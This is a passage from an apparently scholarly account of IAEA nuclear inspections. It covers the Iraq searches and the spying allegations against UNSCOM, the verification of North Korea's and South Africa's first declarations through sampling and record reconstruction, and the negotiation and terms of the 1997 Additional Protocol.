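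The progress reports described calculations for an implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a core of nuclear material until it can sustain a chain reaction. They also covered work on the neutron source, the shaped explosives and the firing system. Organisation charts and payrolls showed a large, well-funded project under the cover name Petrochemical-3, and the papers linked it to the centre at Al Atheer. In October Iraq admitted that it had studied weapon design and had built Al Atheer partly for that purpose.

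Iraq's July declaration listed enrichment equipment and methods. Inspectors could check those against the machines buried in the desert, but they could not tell from the machines what Iraq intended to do with the uranium. Even a complete inventory of Iraq's nuclear material would have left out most of the weapon design work, because calculations and tests with ordinary explosives can be done without it.

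The searches missed another large batch of papers, which Iraq withheld for four years and turned over after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former military head of the weapons programme, defected to Jordan in 1995. The Wisconsin Project's *The Iraqi Bomb* blamed an overcautious IAEA for failing to follow up the leads of 1991. Kelley gives a more favourable account, writing that by the end of 1992 inspectors had destroyed most of the nuclear facilities and had accounted for, destroyed or removed the highly enriched material.

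Unlimited access also meant that there was always somewhere else to search. Informants claimed that Iraq had buried enriched uranium in graveyards, but the Action Team considered this technically implausible and declined to dig them up. Military divers searched the Tigris for the cooling pipes of a rumoured underground reactor and found none. Some environmental samples wrongly implicated Iraq because the IAEA had contaminated them during handling. Whenever the inspectors discarded a lead, critics could say that they had not looked hard enough.

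### Inspection and espionage

The inspectors relied on American intelligence from the beginning. Kelley believes the Action Team would almost certainly not have found the enrichment plants on its own. Western intelligence officers briefed inspectors in Bahrain before they entered Iraq and debriefed them after they left. Nearly all of the American inspectors on the early nuclear teams came from units of the US intelligence community.

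Iraq soon accused the inspectors of spying. During the parking-lot standoff, Kay's team reported its findings by telephone directly to the US State Department, and the UN later apologised for this. Iraq's deputy prime minister called Kay a CIA agent. Kay told the Los Angeles Times that nobody on the teams was spying on Iraq, but conceded that some earlier members had been technicians on loan from intelligence agencies. In July 1992 Iraq kept inspectors out of its Agriculture Ministry until Ekeus agreed to send a team with no members from countries that had fought in the war.

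More serious allegations followed in 1999, and they concerned two separate eavesdropping operations. Both involved UNSCOM, not the IAEA's Action Team.

The first targeted the coded radio traffic of Saddam Hussein's security forces, which UNSCOM believed were helping to hide weapons. Lippman and Gellman (1999) reported in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* that inspectors carried commercial receivers into Iraq in 1996 and 1997, and that analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States interpreted the recordings. The US government confirmed installing interception equipment and said UNSCOM had asked for it. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the Americans passed on the intercepted material relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. Press reports said this material had helped the United States choose targets for its December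 1998 bombing of Iraq.

American officials replied that the same units guarded both the weapons and the regime, so anyone listening for news of the weapons would also hear about the regime. This is a fair point and would apply to almost any search of a security state. But it explains only why the United States overheard the extra material, and does not justify keeping it for other uses. The White House denied using intelligence gathered for UNSCOM to try to overthrow the Iraqi government.

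The second operation would have been a plain abuse of the inspections. On 2 March 1999 The Washington Post reported that American technicians had hidden antennas in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras, to intercept Iraqi military communications. Springer pointed out in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that this had nothing to do with finding banned weapons, and that UNSCOM reportedly did not know about it. The Post relied on documents and unnamed officials. The White House and State Department declined to comment directly on its report, while Ekeus, his successor Richard Butler and UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan denied knowing of any such operation.

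Scott Ritter, a former UNSCOM inspector, went further, claiming that CIA paramilitary officers had served on inspection teams and that nine CIA officials were in Iraq with one team during an attempted coup in June 1996. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, he did not offer proof for all of his claims.

Inspections had broken down before the press reports of 1999 appeared. Iraq had banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, and it had its own reasons to obstruct them, having hidden weapons programmes from the start. The inspectors left shortly before the December bombing, and Iraq refused to let them return. The press reports then made it much harder for UNSCOM to recover. In January, the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999) said that Annan had only rumours and that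 Butler had categorically denied the charges, but acknowledged that the charges would damage disarmament work if true. Butler, already facing criticism in the Security Council, announced in February that he would not seek another term.

A UN panel then recommended that inspectors be UN employees where possible, instead of experts lent by governments, and that they receive intelligence but not supply it. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body that followed these rules. Britain's Iraq Inquiry linked that decision to the spying allegations.

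The IAEA's nuclear inspectors had lost their access to Iraq when UNSCOM did. For four years they followed the country mainly through satellite pictures and news reports, from which they could conclude little. When they returned in late 2002, Iraq cooperated and they found no sign that it had revived its nuclear programme. By then the United States was preparing to invade, partly on the claim that Iraq had revived it.

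Before 1991, inspectors accurately checked Iraq's declared fuel but learned almost nothing about the laboratories next door. The searches under Resolution 687 exposed most of the hidden programme, but they required Iraq to open its military and security sites to inspectors who might pass what they saw to governments that were bombing the country. UNSCOM could not credibly promise to prevent this, because it did not control what the United States did with the information, or perhaps even what American technicians had put inside its cameras.

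## North Korea and South Africa: two first declarations put to the test

Soon after its discoveries in Iraq, the IAEA had to check the first declarations of two states that had run important nuclear plants outside safeguards for years. South Africa submitted its declaration in October 1991 and North Korea in May 1992. Unlike Iraq, neither had just lost a war, so inspectors had only the rights in an ordinary comprehensive safeguards agreement and whatever else the state chose to allow.

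A first declaration is harder to check than later ones because inspectors have no previously verified stock from which to start the material balance. They must also work out what the plants produced while no independent body was monitoring them.

### North Korea's single campaign

North Korea joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. Its nuclear centre at Yongbyon had a small reactor and a nearly finished reprocessing plant, which it called the Radiochemical Laboratory. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, North Korea declared less than 100 grams of plutonium from the plant, all from a single production run that used a few dozen damaged fuel rods. According to an account published by IPPNW (2023), an international physicians' group that opposes nuclear weapons, North Korea removed the rods during a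 reactor shutdown in 1989 and carried out the production run in March 1990.

Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, visited North Korea in May 1992 and asked whether it had practised in a pilot plant before building the full-size one. His hosts said that they had gone straight to building the full-size plant after an experiment in the 1970s that yielded a few grams. Blix recounted this in a briefing to the UN Security Council, published by the IAEA (1993).

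Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the liquid waste, and wiped surfaces in the plant's glove boxes. North Korea had no explicit duty to allow the wiping, a technique the IAEA had only just begun to use in Iraq. Former IAEA staff recall in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of recorded conversations, that the North Koreans agreed readily because they did not know what a laboratory could learn from the wipes.

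### What the samples showed

Plutonium from a reactor is a mixture of isotopes, forms of the element that differ in weight. Reactor fuel first produces mainly plutonium-239, and the longer the fuel stays in the reactor, the more of that plutonium turns into plutonium-240. The proportions of the isotopes show roughly how long the fuel was in use. Reprocessing leaves traces of plutonium in the waste. If the declared plutonium and the declared waste came from the same fuel, their isotope proportions should match and fit the reactor's declared history.

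By July 1992 inspectors had found that the plutonium North Korea had declared did not match the waste it had shown them. This suggested that the country had other plutonium it had not declared and other waste it had not shown. Blix compared the plutonium and waste to two gloves from different pairs, which meant that the matching gloves should exist somewhere.

Laboratories can also estimate when an operator separated plutonium. One isotope, plutonium-241, decays into a different element, americium-241, with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, and it then builds up again at a known rate. If R is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining plutonium-241 atom, the time since separation is

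t = (14.3 / ln 2) × ln(1 + R) years

The formula ignores the decay of americium, which is negligible over a few years. In a sample measured in June 1992, plutonium separated in March 1990 should contain about 12 americium atoms for every 100 atoms of plutonium-241. Plutonium separated a year earlier should contain about 17, and a year later about 6.

All material from one campaign should give the same age, so clearly different ages are evidence of more than one. The method can mislead if the operator did not remove all the americium, which makes the plutonium look older. It can also mislead if the operator mixed two batches, which gives an age in between. Dust from the glove boxes is useful because it may contain traces of batches the operator never handed over.

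The account published by IPPNW links the July 1992 findings to differing amounts of americium in the samples. The IAEA concluded that North Korea had probably run several campaigns. Albright thought that traditional safeguards might have missed the discrepancies (*Presentations by David Albright*).

But the inspectors could not determine from the samples how much plutonium was missing from the declaration. A drop of waste has the same isotopic proportions whether it comes from a bucket or a large tank. Blix told the Security Council that the undeclared plutonium might amount to grams or kilograms.

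### The two waste sites

The missing waste was a better target for a search than the missing plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but Blix estimated that separating each kilogram produces about 200 cubic metres of waste.

In September 1992 North Korea let IAEA officials briefly visit a building near the reprocessing plant. They saw one storey with some military equipment. Satellite pictures taken during construction, which the United States gave the IAEA, later showed that the building also had a lower storey, which landscaping had since hidden. Pictures from that autumn showed workers covering a second site with earth, removing the road to it and planting trees. The site's layout closely resembled that of a waste site at Tuwaitha in Iraq.

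The IAEA asked to return to the building and take samples, and then to visit the second site. North Korea replied that both were military sites with no nuclear role. It also objected that the request relied on information from a third party. After two months of meetings and another inspection, Blix formally requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993.

### A power to request access

Under the 1972 model agreement, the IAEA may make a special inspection to check a special report or if it considers a state's information inadequate. Such an inspection can add to the agreed amount of routine inspection or give inspectors access to places and records beyond the usual ones.

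The state and the IAEA must first consult, and access normally requires the state's consent. If they disagree, they can use the safeguards agreement's procedure for settling disputes. But the IAEA's Board of Governors, which represents 35 member states, may decide that access is "essential and urgent" and call on the state to grant it without waiting for that procedure. If the IAEA still can't verify that no nuclear material has gone to weapons, the Board may report this to the Security Council. The safeguards agreement does not allow inspectors to enter by force.

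The IAEA had carried out only one special inspection before, at the invitation of a new Romanian government that wanted to clarify its predecessor's activities. It had never demanded one at an undeclared site against a state's wishes.

The Board met in closed session in late February and saw the satellite pictures. On 25 February it declared access to the two sites essential and urgent. One former official argues in PNNL's series that the Board's acceptance of third-party information was the more important outcome. Until then, the Board had held that IAEA staff should not use information that only some states could provide.

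North Korea announced on 12 March that it was withdrawing from the treaty. In a statement reproduced in the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), it accused the United States of fabricating the intelligence and the IAEA of siding with the Americans. It argued that inspectors who got into one military site would soon demand access to another, exposing the country's defences to an enemy. American and South Korean forces had just resumed a large joint exercise.

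The worry about exposing military sites was reasonable, given how closely inspectors in Iraq had worked with American intelligence. But it was a weaker reason to refuse this request, because the doubts had started with the IAEA's own samples, both sites lay inside a declared nuclear centre, and Blix offered to discuss ways to protect military secrets as long as inspectors could take samples.

On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement for refusing inspectors access, and reported it to the Security Council. The Board also found that the IAEA could not verify that no material had gone to weapons, which is a weaker finding than that some had.

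The Security Council also failed to obtain access. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993 but still refused to open the two sites. *IAEA Safeguards* (Rockwood, Mayhew and colleagues, 2019) lists special inspections among the powers that states have since begun to challenge again.

### The lost reactor core

The reactor's fuel offered another way to estimate how much plutonium North Korea had separated. North Korea said that, apart from the damaged rods, the fuel in the reactor was its original load. American officials suspected that North Korea had removed up to a full load in 1989 and reprocessed it. Fuel loaded as a replacement in 1989 would have spent fewer years in the reactor than the original load, and inspectors could have detected the difference by measuring rods whose positions they knew.

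From February 1993 the IAEA told North Korea which fuel rods inspectors would need to select, set aside and secure when the operator emptied the reactor. In May 1994 North Korea announced that it had begun unloading the fuel. It rejected three IAEA alternatives and proposed a procedure that the agency said could not establish the fuel's history. Within weeks the operator had removed the rods without the measures inspectors needed. The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994) called the result irreversible.

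Inspectors could still watch the rods afterwards and be reasonably confident that nobody diverted them, but this did not help them work out how much plutonium North Korea had produced earlier. In late 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze the Yongbyon plants under IAEA supervision, which left that question unsettled.

The dispute was still going on in 2005. The Nautilus Institute's *The North Korean Plutonium Stock Mid 2005* gave a worst case of 8 to 9 kg of undeclared plutonium from the Yongbyon reactor, slightly more than one significant quantity. Some American agencies added 1 to 2 kg from an older research reactor, while others and the IAEA thought that reactor had yielded no more than a few hundred grams.

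The inspectors therefore needed only about two months to detect that the declaration was wrong, but they could not establish the correct figure without the waste, the fuel or reliable operating records, all of which North Korea controlled.

### South Africa's uranium

South Africa signed its safeguards agreement in September 1991 and sent its first declaration on 30 October. The declaration listed hundreds of kilograms of enriched uranium, including metal from bombs the country had secretly dismantled, but did not mention the bombs. Waldo Stumpf, the head of South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation, said the government feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq. The Institute for Science and International Security held that the treaty did not oblige the country to reveal past weapons work. The declaration could therefore be complete without mentioning the bombs, as long as it included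 all the uranium.

Many African governments doubted that South Africa's declaration was complete. At the IAEA's annual conference, member states asked the agency to verify that it was, and Blix appointed a team of senior inspectors for the task.

The team's main subject was the pilot enrichment plant at Pelindaba, near Pretoria, which had made highly enriched uranium between 1978 and 1989. An enrichment plant takes in uranium and separates it into a small enriched product and a large depleted remainder. Apart from losses, the uranium-235 that goes in should equal the uranium-235 that comes out:

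uranium-235 in feed = uranium-235 in product + uranium-235 in depleted uranium + losses

The team's first calculation showed an apparent discrepancy. The plant had measured its enriched product reasonably well but had no formal programme to control measurements of the depleted uranium, because managers considered it almost worthless.

A small error in measuring depleted uranium can make material appear to be missing. Suppose a plant processes 100 tonnes of natural uranium and makes about 350 kg of highly enriched uranium, leaving 99.65 tonnes of depleted uranium. If the plant records the uranium-235 content of the depleted uranium as 0.375% when it is really 0.400%, the balance will be short by about 25 kg of uranium-235, or one significant quantity, even though nobody has taken anything.

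South Africa first offered the team the pilot plant's operating records. The team wanted more, so South Africa added accounts from both its enrichment plants, import figures, and electricity records going back to 1980. It withheld shipping documents for some of the imported uranium to keep the suppliers' names confidential.

The team was lucky that much of this material existed. Many of the records went back to the mid-1970s, far beyond the required five years.

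The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (September 1992) reported that the team had found no evidence of missing material or facilities. It suggested that weaknesses in the old accounts might have caused the discrepancies at both enrichment plants. The finding was cautious and interim because the team had not yet explained the discrepancies.

### The disclosure of 1993

On 24 March 1993, twelve days after North Korea announced its withdrawal, President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and part of a seventh. It had started dismantling them in 1990 and had returned their highly enriched uranium to the Atomic Energy Corporation ten days before the safeguards agreement took effect.

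South Africa invited the IAEA to examine the former programme and visit any place connected with it. Demetrius Perricos, who led the team, recalled in PNNL's series that the government offered access in writing, "anytime, anyplace to anyone". The inspectors used this access to visit weapons workshops, explosives laboratories, storage vaults and an abandoned coal mine that had once held the first device. They also interviewed senior staff.

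South Africa had been less open before the disclosure. In 1992 the IAEA asked to see Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari Desert, and found a metal building on a concrete floor. South African officials said the air force used it for storage and as a workshop. Rosenthal and colleagues write that the concrete concealed a shaft for nuclear tests. The IAEA team correctly reported no evidence of testing there, as South Africa had never carried out a test in either of the site's two shafts.

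The team had also visited an abandoned building at Pelindaba, which officials described as a former general-purpose facility for reactor research. Rosenthal and colleagues consider the building a strong sign of weapons work. They say questions about both places and the uranium discrepancies contributed to South Africa's decision to disclose. Perricos said the IAEA would otherwise have had to raise the matter itself, because the country had far more highly enriched uranium than its research reactor needed. But the IAEA had not raised it in its 1992 report, so it is hard to know how soon it would have done so.

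### Rebuilding 15 years of production

The team made four more visits to work on the discrepancies, concentrating on the highly enriched uranium. Inspectors went back through records of when the pilot plant had run and stopped, and questioned its staff about them. They reconstructed 15 years of operation with hand calculators.

The daily records allowed a second estimate that did not depend so heavily on the badly measured depleted uranium. The team could use the equipment in service, the operating conditions and the power consumed to work out how much highly enriched uranium the plant was able to make. Technical reports from the time described chemical losses peculiar to the plant's process. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (2015) notes that the plant made less weapon-grade uranium than expected. An estimate based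 on its design capacity alone could therefore have suggested that South Africa was hiding some.

A state could forge such records, so the team checked their age. South Africa would not let the full archive leave the country but released some original pages. Government agencies in several countries, including the FBI, examined the paper and ink and agreed that the dates were right. The inspector who did most of the reconstruction said he had never doubted the records, because he had come to recognise the habits of the people who wrote them.

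Inspectors also analysed the uranium itself and estimated how much remained in waste. The waste was in thousands of drums on a hill where cobras lived. Perricos admitted that it was hard to choose a properly random sample when this could mean reaching the last drum in the last row.

By September 1993, nearly two years after inspections began, the work had greatly reduced the discrepancy at the pilot plant. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) said it was "reasonable to conclude" that the uranium balance was consistent and that the declared highly enriched uranium matched what the plant could have produced. The IAEA allowed for the usual uncertainty in old accounts, so it judged the remaining gap plausible without proving that every kilogram was present.

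By then the IAEA had sent 22 inspection missions and carried out more than 150 inspections, but it had not yet resolved the discrepancy at the second enrichment plant, which made low-enriched uranium. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* reports that the IAEA's statement for 2010 was the first to include South Africa among the states where the agency had found no sign of undeclared material or activities. The delay was also partly due to the IAEA giving this assurance only to states with an Additional Protocol, which South Africa did not adopt until 2002.

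### The weapons papers

The weapons records were less complete than the uranium records. De Klerk's government had ordered the destruction of the weapons programme's documents on 17 March 1993 and completed it on 23 March, the day before his speech.

Some papers survived, including logbooks on the assembly of the weapons. South Africa did not want foreign weapons experts to study the designs, so Perricos spent about four days in a vault with a Norwegian colleague whose Dutch helped with the Afrikaans. They checked the numbers on the remaining components against the logbooks and dismantling lists. A separate audit of transfer records showed that the highly enriched uranium sent to the weapons makers had come back.

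The inspectors could not check everything this way. South Africa said it had kept no records of dismantling its experimental devices or its first device, which it had built for a demonstration test. It also had no records for the natural and depleted uranium it had used in experiments, which it considered ordinary metal. The IAEA could say only that it saw no indication that substantial amounts were missing.

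Once they had finished, the inspectors wanted the remaining design papers destroyed too, since anyone who obtained them could use them to build a bomb. They loaded the papers onto trucks and burned them in the desert. Perricos acknowledged that he could not rule out that someone had kept copies. Burning the papers also made it harder to repeat the team's checks. Perricos's notes went into a safe at the IAEA, and he later said he did not know what had happened to them.

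### How much cooperation explains

The evidence behind the IAEA's findings in South Africa and North Korea is mixed, and it does not fully support the view that the agency succeeded in South Africa because the government cooperated and failed in North Korea because the government did not.

| Finding | What it mainly rested on |
|---|---|
| North Korea separated plutonium more than once | Physical evidence: plutonium, waste and surface samples |
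| North Korea concealed apparent waste sites | Physical evidence: satellite pictures |
| South Africa declared the highly enriched uranium its plant could have made | Original operating records, supported by measurements |
| South Africa took the highly enriched uranium out of its weapons | Original transfer records, and uranium under safeguards |
| South Africa dismantled six weapons and part of a seventh | Surviving logbooks and components, supported by interviews |
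| South Africa kept no copies of its weapons designs | Its word |

The first two findings required little or no goodwill. North Korea allowed the samples, but probably because it misjudged what they would reveal. A state that knows what laboratories can detect may clean its glove boxes or refuse to let inspectors wipe them.

Because South African officials cooperated, inspectors got into the archives and workshops much faster than they could have by forcing their way in. But the records were useful because plant workers had written them years earlier for their own purposes, and because managers had not thrown them away after five years. If the operating records had burned with the weapons papers, the officials could have offered little more than their recollections. At Tokai, too, cooperation could not fully make up for poor past measurements.

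In 1992 South Africa let inspectors into every place they asked to see, but it still hid the purpose of at least one of those places.

South Africa also had less to lose from an investigation. It had already given up its weapons and put their uranium under safeguards, so openness could help confirm its account. North Korea's samples indicated that it still had undeclared plutonium, which openness would probably have exposed. These two cases can't show how much cooperation itself helped the inspectors, because South Africa both cooperated and seems to have declared its material accurately.

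## The Additional Protocol: wider declarations and wider access

Inspectors had no established right to enter South Africa's weapons workshops or to wipe North Korea's glove boxes. They got this access because South Africa's government invited them and their North Korean hosts saw no harm in the wiping. Iraq's hidden programme had already persuaded most IAEA members that inspectors needed firmer rights, and on 15 May 1997 the agency's Board of Governors approved the Model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540).

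A state that adopts the model signs its own protocol in addition to its safeguards agreement, and the protocol prevails if the two conflict. If the state's safeguards agreement is comprehensive, it must accept every measure in the model. The model's text is annexed to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997).

The agency's members first had to settle whether they needed a new agreement. The IAEA already had a duty to check that declarations were complete, and that duty arguably implied the powers to carry it out. In 1995 Spain suggested that the Board could issue a declaration interpreting the existing agreements, while Egypt wanted a restrictive reading. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the secretariat, the IAEA's permanent staff, favored caution because each agreement was a contract between the agency and one state,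 and the agency could not decide alone what it meant. The agency also could not rely on voluntary permission, which a state could withdraw.

The secretariat therefore started with measures it thought the old agreements allowed, including environmental sampling in places inspectors already visited. By the end of June 1997 it had taken first samples at eight enrichment plants and at 39 hot cells, shielded chambers where operators handle highly radioactive material by remote control. It put the measures that needed new legal authority into the Protocol.

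### What a state has to add

Declarations under a comprehensive safeguards agreement mostly follow nuclear material. Article 2 of the Protocol extends them to buildings, equipment and plans that may involve none:

- a description of every building on each nuclear site, including its use, with a map;
- research on the nuclear fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material, if the state funds, controls or specifically authorises it;
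- the scale of work at any place engaged in 15 listed activities, such as making centrifuge rotors or building hot cells;
- uranium mines and ore-processing plants, and any stock of more than ten tonnes of uranium not yet pure enough for full safeguards;
- material that the IAEA has exempted from safeguards, and certain waste on which safeguards have ended;
- exports of listed nuclear equipment, every quarter, and confirmation of imports if the IAEA asks for it;
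- general plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years.

The state sends most of this within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force and updates it by 15 May each year. For private research on enrichment, reprocessing and some kinds of waste treatment, it only has to make "every reasonable effort" to inform the agency. It does not have to report private research on reactor design.

The state draws the boundary of each nuclear site, so it has some control over which buildings it has to describe. The Protocol limits this control by requiring the site to include buildings that provide essential services to the plant, such as waste stores, and by letting the IAEA ask about activities outside the boundary that seem connected to the site.

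The protocol has some gaps by design. Rosenthal and colleagues point out that its equipment lists exclude items with both nuclear and ordinary uses, as well as items specific to building the weapon. The secretariat had proposed verifying imports and exports, but the final text does not require systematic verification of either.

### Where inspectors may go

The Protocol calls the new visits complementary access. Article 4 gives the grounds for them, and the grounds depend on the place.

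| Place | Ground for a visit | What inspectors may do | If the state cannot give access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any building on a nuclear site | To assure that nothing undeclared is there | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, apply seals | No exception |
| Mines, ore plants, and declared stocks or waste outside full safeguards | To assure that nothing undeclared is there | Look around, count and measure material, take samples, examine records | No exception |
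| Decommissioned plants | To confirm that the plant is out of use | As on a nuclear site | No exception |
| Declared research without nuclear material, and workshops making listed equipment | To resolve a question or inconsistency | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, examine production and shipping records | Every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means |
| Anywhere else in the country | To resolve a question or inconsistency | Take environmental samples; look around and measure radiation only if the samples do not settle the matter | Every reasonable effort at adjacent places or by other means |

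Inspectors can enter a building on a nuclear site without suspecting anything, so a state can no longer keep them out of a laboratory next to a declared reactor. Away from nuclear sites and declared material, they can seek access only to resolve a question about whether the state's declaration is correct and complete, or an inconsistency in it. The IAEA decides whether such a question exists, but it normally has to let the state explain first.

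The agency can base its question on information from any source. South Korea proposed in 1996 that inspectors should be able to ask for samples outside declared nuclear locations only if the state's own information or an earlier visit had raised a doubt. The secretariat objected that this would rule out public sources, and no other delegation supported the idea. North Korea's complaint in 1993 that the agency had relied on a third party's information would therefore carry little weight under the Protocol.

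The Protocol gave inspectors an explicit right to take environmental samples. The Board must first approve the method and its procedures for wide-area sampling, in which inspectors would collect air, water or soil at many points to look for a plant nobody has located. China had objected that nobody had yet shown that wide-area sampling worked. Some European states doubted its usefulness where borders are close and rivers run through several countries with nuclear industries.

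Inspectors give at least 24 hours' written notice that states their reasons and planned activities. If they are already on a nuclear site for an inspection or a design check, they can ask to see another building there at two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. Egypt and Syria wanted at least 48 hours for every visit. But the secretariat reported that in 34 of 35 field trials, inspectors already at a site had got into other places on it within 15 minutes.

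A day's notice is enough time to empty a workshop, but it is less helpful for evading sampling, because fine uranium particles lodge in cracks and ventilation ducts and are hard to remove completely.

### No checking by rote

Article 4 forbids the IAEA to verify the new declarations "mechanistically or systematically". The phrase was a reaction to ordinary safeguards, under which the agency must reach a technical conclusion for every material balance area, usually once a year. Many states felt that inspectors sometimes did this without asking whether each check was worth making. They did not want the same routine in factories and laboratories outside the regulated nuclear industry.

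Japan proposed the ban on "mechanistically or systematically" verifying the declared information in July 1996, and Germany later proposed similar wording. The secretariat had little reason to resist, since it had no plans for systematic checks and most of the new information was descriptive. Nobody defined the two adverbs, and Rosenthal and colleagues found that some delegations did not understand how they differed, if they did.

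When inspectors check a store at random, they can calculate their chance of detecting a diversion. Under the ban, they have no comparable figure for complementary access, because they choose places by judgement. Germany suggested random sampling as one way of choosing, but the United States argued that this contradicted the idea of selecting, and the committee left it out.

Suppose a state has 300 buildings on its nuclear sites, one of which hides undeclared work, and inspectors visit ten a year. If they drew ten at random each year, their chance of entering the right building within a decade would be

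1 − (1 − 10/300)^10 ≈ 0.29

Visiting every building in turn would take 30 years. Inspectors who follow up an unexplained power line or mismatched paperwork should do better than either method, unless the state has learned what attracts their attention. The ban therefore probably makes the IAEA only slightly worse at detection. But it also leaves the agency unable to say how likely it is to have missed something, and some declared buildings may never be visited.

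### Managed access

Under Article 7, a state can ask for managed access to stop the spread of information that would help others make nuclear weapons, to meet safety or physical protection requirements, or to protect commercial secrets. Germany had also proposed "classified information" as a reason, but the Netherlands objected that a state could then label whatever it wanted as classified. The committee dropped "national security" too, because it was open to different interpretations.

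The state decides which details are commercially sensitive. But the arrangements for protecting them may not stop inspectors from doing what is necessary to give "credible assurance" that nothing undeclared is there, and the negotiators understood that the IAEA would decide what was necessary. Article 7 does not list permitted methods, so a state might cover a machine, switch off screens, put papers away or propose a route through the building, as long as the inspectors can still give that assurance.

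Article 5 creates the duty to offer another way of answering it, but only for the places in the last two rows of the table. On a nuclear site, the state may restrict what inspectors see, but it can't offer documents or a meeting instead of letting them in.

In an invented case, a state has declared Building 12, on the site of a research reactor, as a workshop for coating metal parts. During a routine inspection of the reactor, inspectors notice a heavy new power cable running to the workshop. At 9 a.m. they hand over a written request to enter at 11 to check that nobody is enriching uranium there.

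The workshop contains a coating machine whose design the owner wants to keep from competitors. The state asks for managed access, and the two sides agree that the owner may cover the nozzles inside the machine and turn off the control screens. The inspectors may walk through every room, follow the machine's pipes and cables, carry a radiation detector around it, and take wipe samples from the floor, the ventilation outlet and the machine's exhaust.

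The inspectors find that the cable supplies a furnace and vacuum pumps, and they see no equipment for feeding uranium into the machine or collecting it afterwards. The detector shows only background radiation, and the laboratory later finds no unusual uranium particles in the wipes. These observations largely answer the question without revealing anything about the nozzles.

Wipes that showed no uranium would not be enough alone, because an enrichment machine that had never run would leave none behind. If the covered section were large enough to hide such a machine, the inspectors could insist on seeing more of it, perhaps from an angle that still concealed the nozzles. They could also ask the state to clarify its declaration. They could not demand the workshop's production records, because Article 6 does not list records among the things they may examine in a building on a nuclear site.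 The owner could still volunteer them.

If the same machine were in an undeclared private factory, the cable would justify a visit only if it raised a question about the state's declaration. The inspectors would start by taking environmental samples. If the state had no legal power to let them in, the state might instead offer the owner's purchase records and samples from the neighbouring plot.

Two hours is not long to negotiate such terms, and Rosenthal and colleagues found nothing in the record on how the two sides should do it. States can prepare by marking sensitive places in their declarations. The secretariat said this had worked easily in the field trials. South Africa thought requiring it for every building would be impractical, and the final text made it optional.

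### What the negotiators traded

Delegates from 61 states worked on the text in four rounds of meetings between July 1996 and April 1997. Their most basic disagreement was over whether inspectors should need a reason to visit a place. Japan, Brazil, Egypt, Argentina and Belgium wanted to allow access only to resolve a question or inconsistency, and Brazil wanted the inconsistency to be "significant". Australia, Sweden, Greece, New Zealand and Denmark thought this too narrow. The United States argued that inspectors needed almost unrestricted access to nuclear sites, and that they would be "fighting the last war" if they could not also deal with undeclared ones.

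The committee compromised by allowing freer access to places that held nuclear material than to places that did not. Governments already regulated most of the places that held it, which made this easier to accept. The committee rejected the word "significant", which would have given states an argument for refusing visits.

The constitutional objections were harder to meet. Germany pointed out that many of its research bodies needed no licence or registration, so the government might not know what they were doing. Belgium proposed making the duty to report subject to national law. The secretariat replied that a state could then make the Protocol ineffective by passing a law, and several delegations added that a state which signs a treaty has to adapt its laws to it. Spain accepted that international law came first, but objected to provisions that conflicted with constitutional protection of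 private property.

The committee eventually removed every reference to constitutional obligations and used the phrase "every reasonable effort" for private research and for places without nuclear material. Mexico warned that the phrase might create loopholes, while the chairman and the British delegation insisted that it was a serious obligation. Both sides were probably right, because a government can use the phrase to respect a factory owner's rights or as an excuse not to cooperate, and the text contains no test for telling which it is doing.

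States that feared intrusion won other protections. At declared locations, inspectors need the Board's agreement before using techniques that the Protocol does not list. The IAEA must also report its activities to the state within 60 days and keep a strict system for protecting confidential information.

The non-nuclear-weapon states also wanted to know what the five nuclear-weapon states would accept. At the Board's meeting in May 1997, Britain and France offered measures for activities involving non-nuclear-weapon states, including complementary access. Russia and China made similar offers but did not include complementary access. The United States offered to accept the whole Protocol, except for information and places of direct national security significance. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the Board could have approved the model Protocol without these offers.

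### The American exclusion

The United States wrote this exception into Article 1 of its own protocol. According to the U.S. Code, the government will not allow inspections of anything the exception covers or declare any information about it. This goes well beyond managed access, under which the state still declares a place and inspectors still enter it.

The U.S. Senate Foreign Relations Committee recommended ratification with two conditions and eight understandings. One condition in the Senate's resolution required the president to certify that rules for using the exclusion would be in force within 180 days of ratification.

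American law also requires the government to give the site's owner or operator a separate written notice for each visit, stating its purpose, why the IAEA chose the place, what the inspectors will do, when they will arrive and who they are. Inspectors and government escorts must show identification before they enter. Unless the Protocol requires it, inspections may not extend to prices, personnel files, patents, research data or most financial and sales data. This limit does not apply to production and shipment figures, which inspectors can compare with a declaration.

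Under the U.S. Code, the IAEA may take environmental samples at a particular American location only after the president determines that sampling there would improve the agency's ability to detect undeclared work in a non-nuclear-weapon state and would not expose anything of direct national security significance.

These limits do less damage in the United States than they would elsewhere. The country is known to have nuclear weapons, so inspectors there are not trying to rule out a secret weapons programme. A non-nuclear-weapon state gets no such exclusion. *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2017) notes that inspectors may visit its military facilities under both the safeguards agreement and the Protocol.

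### Judging the whole state

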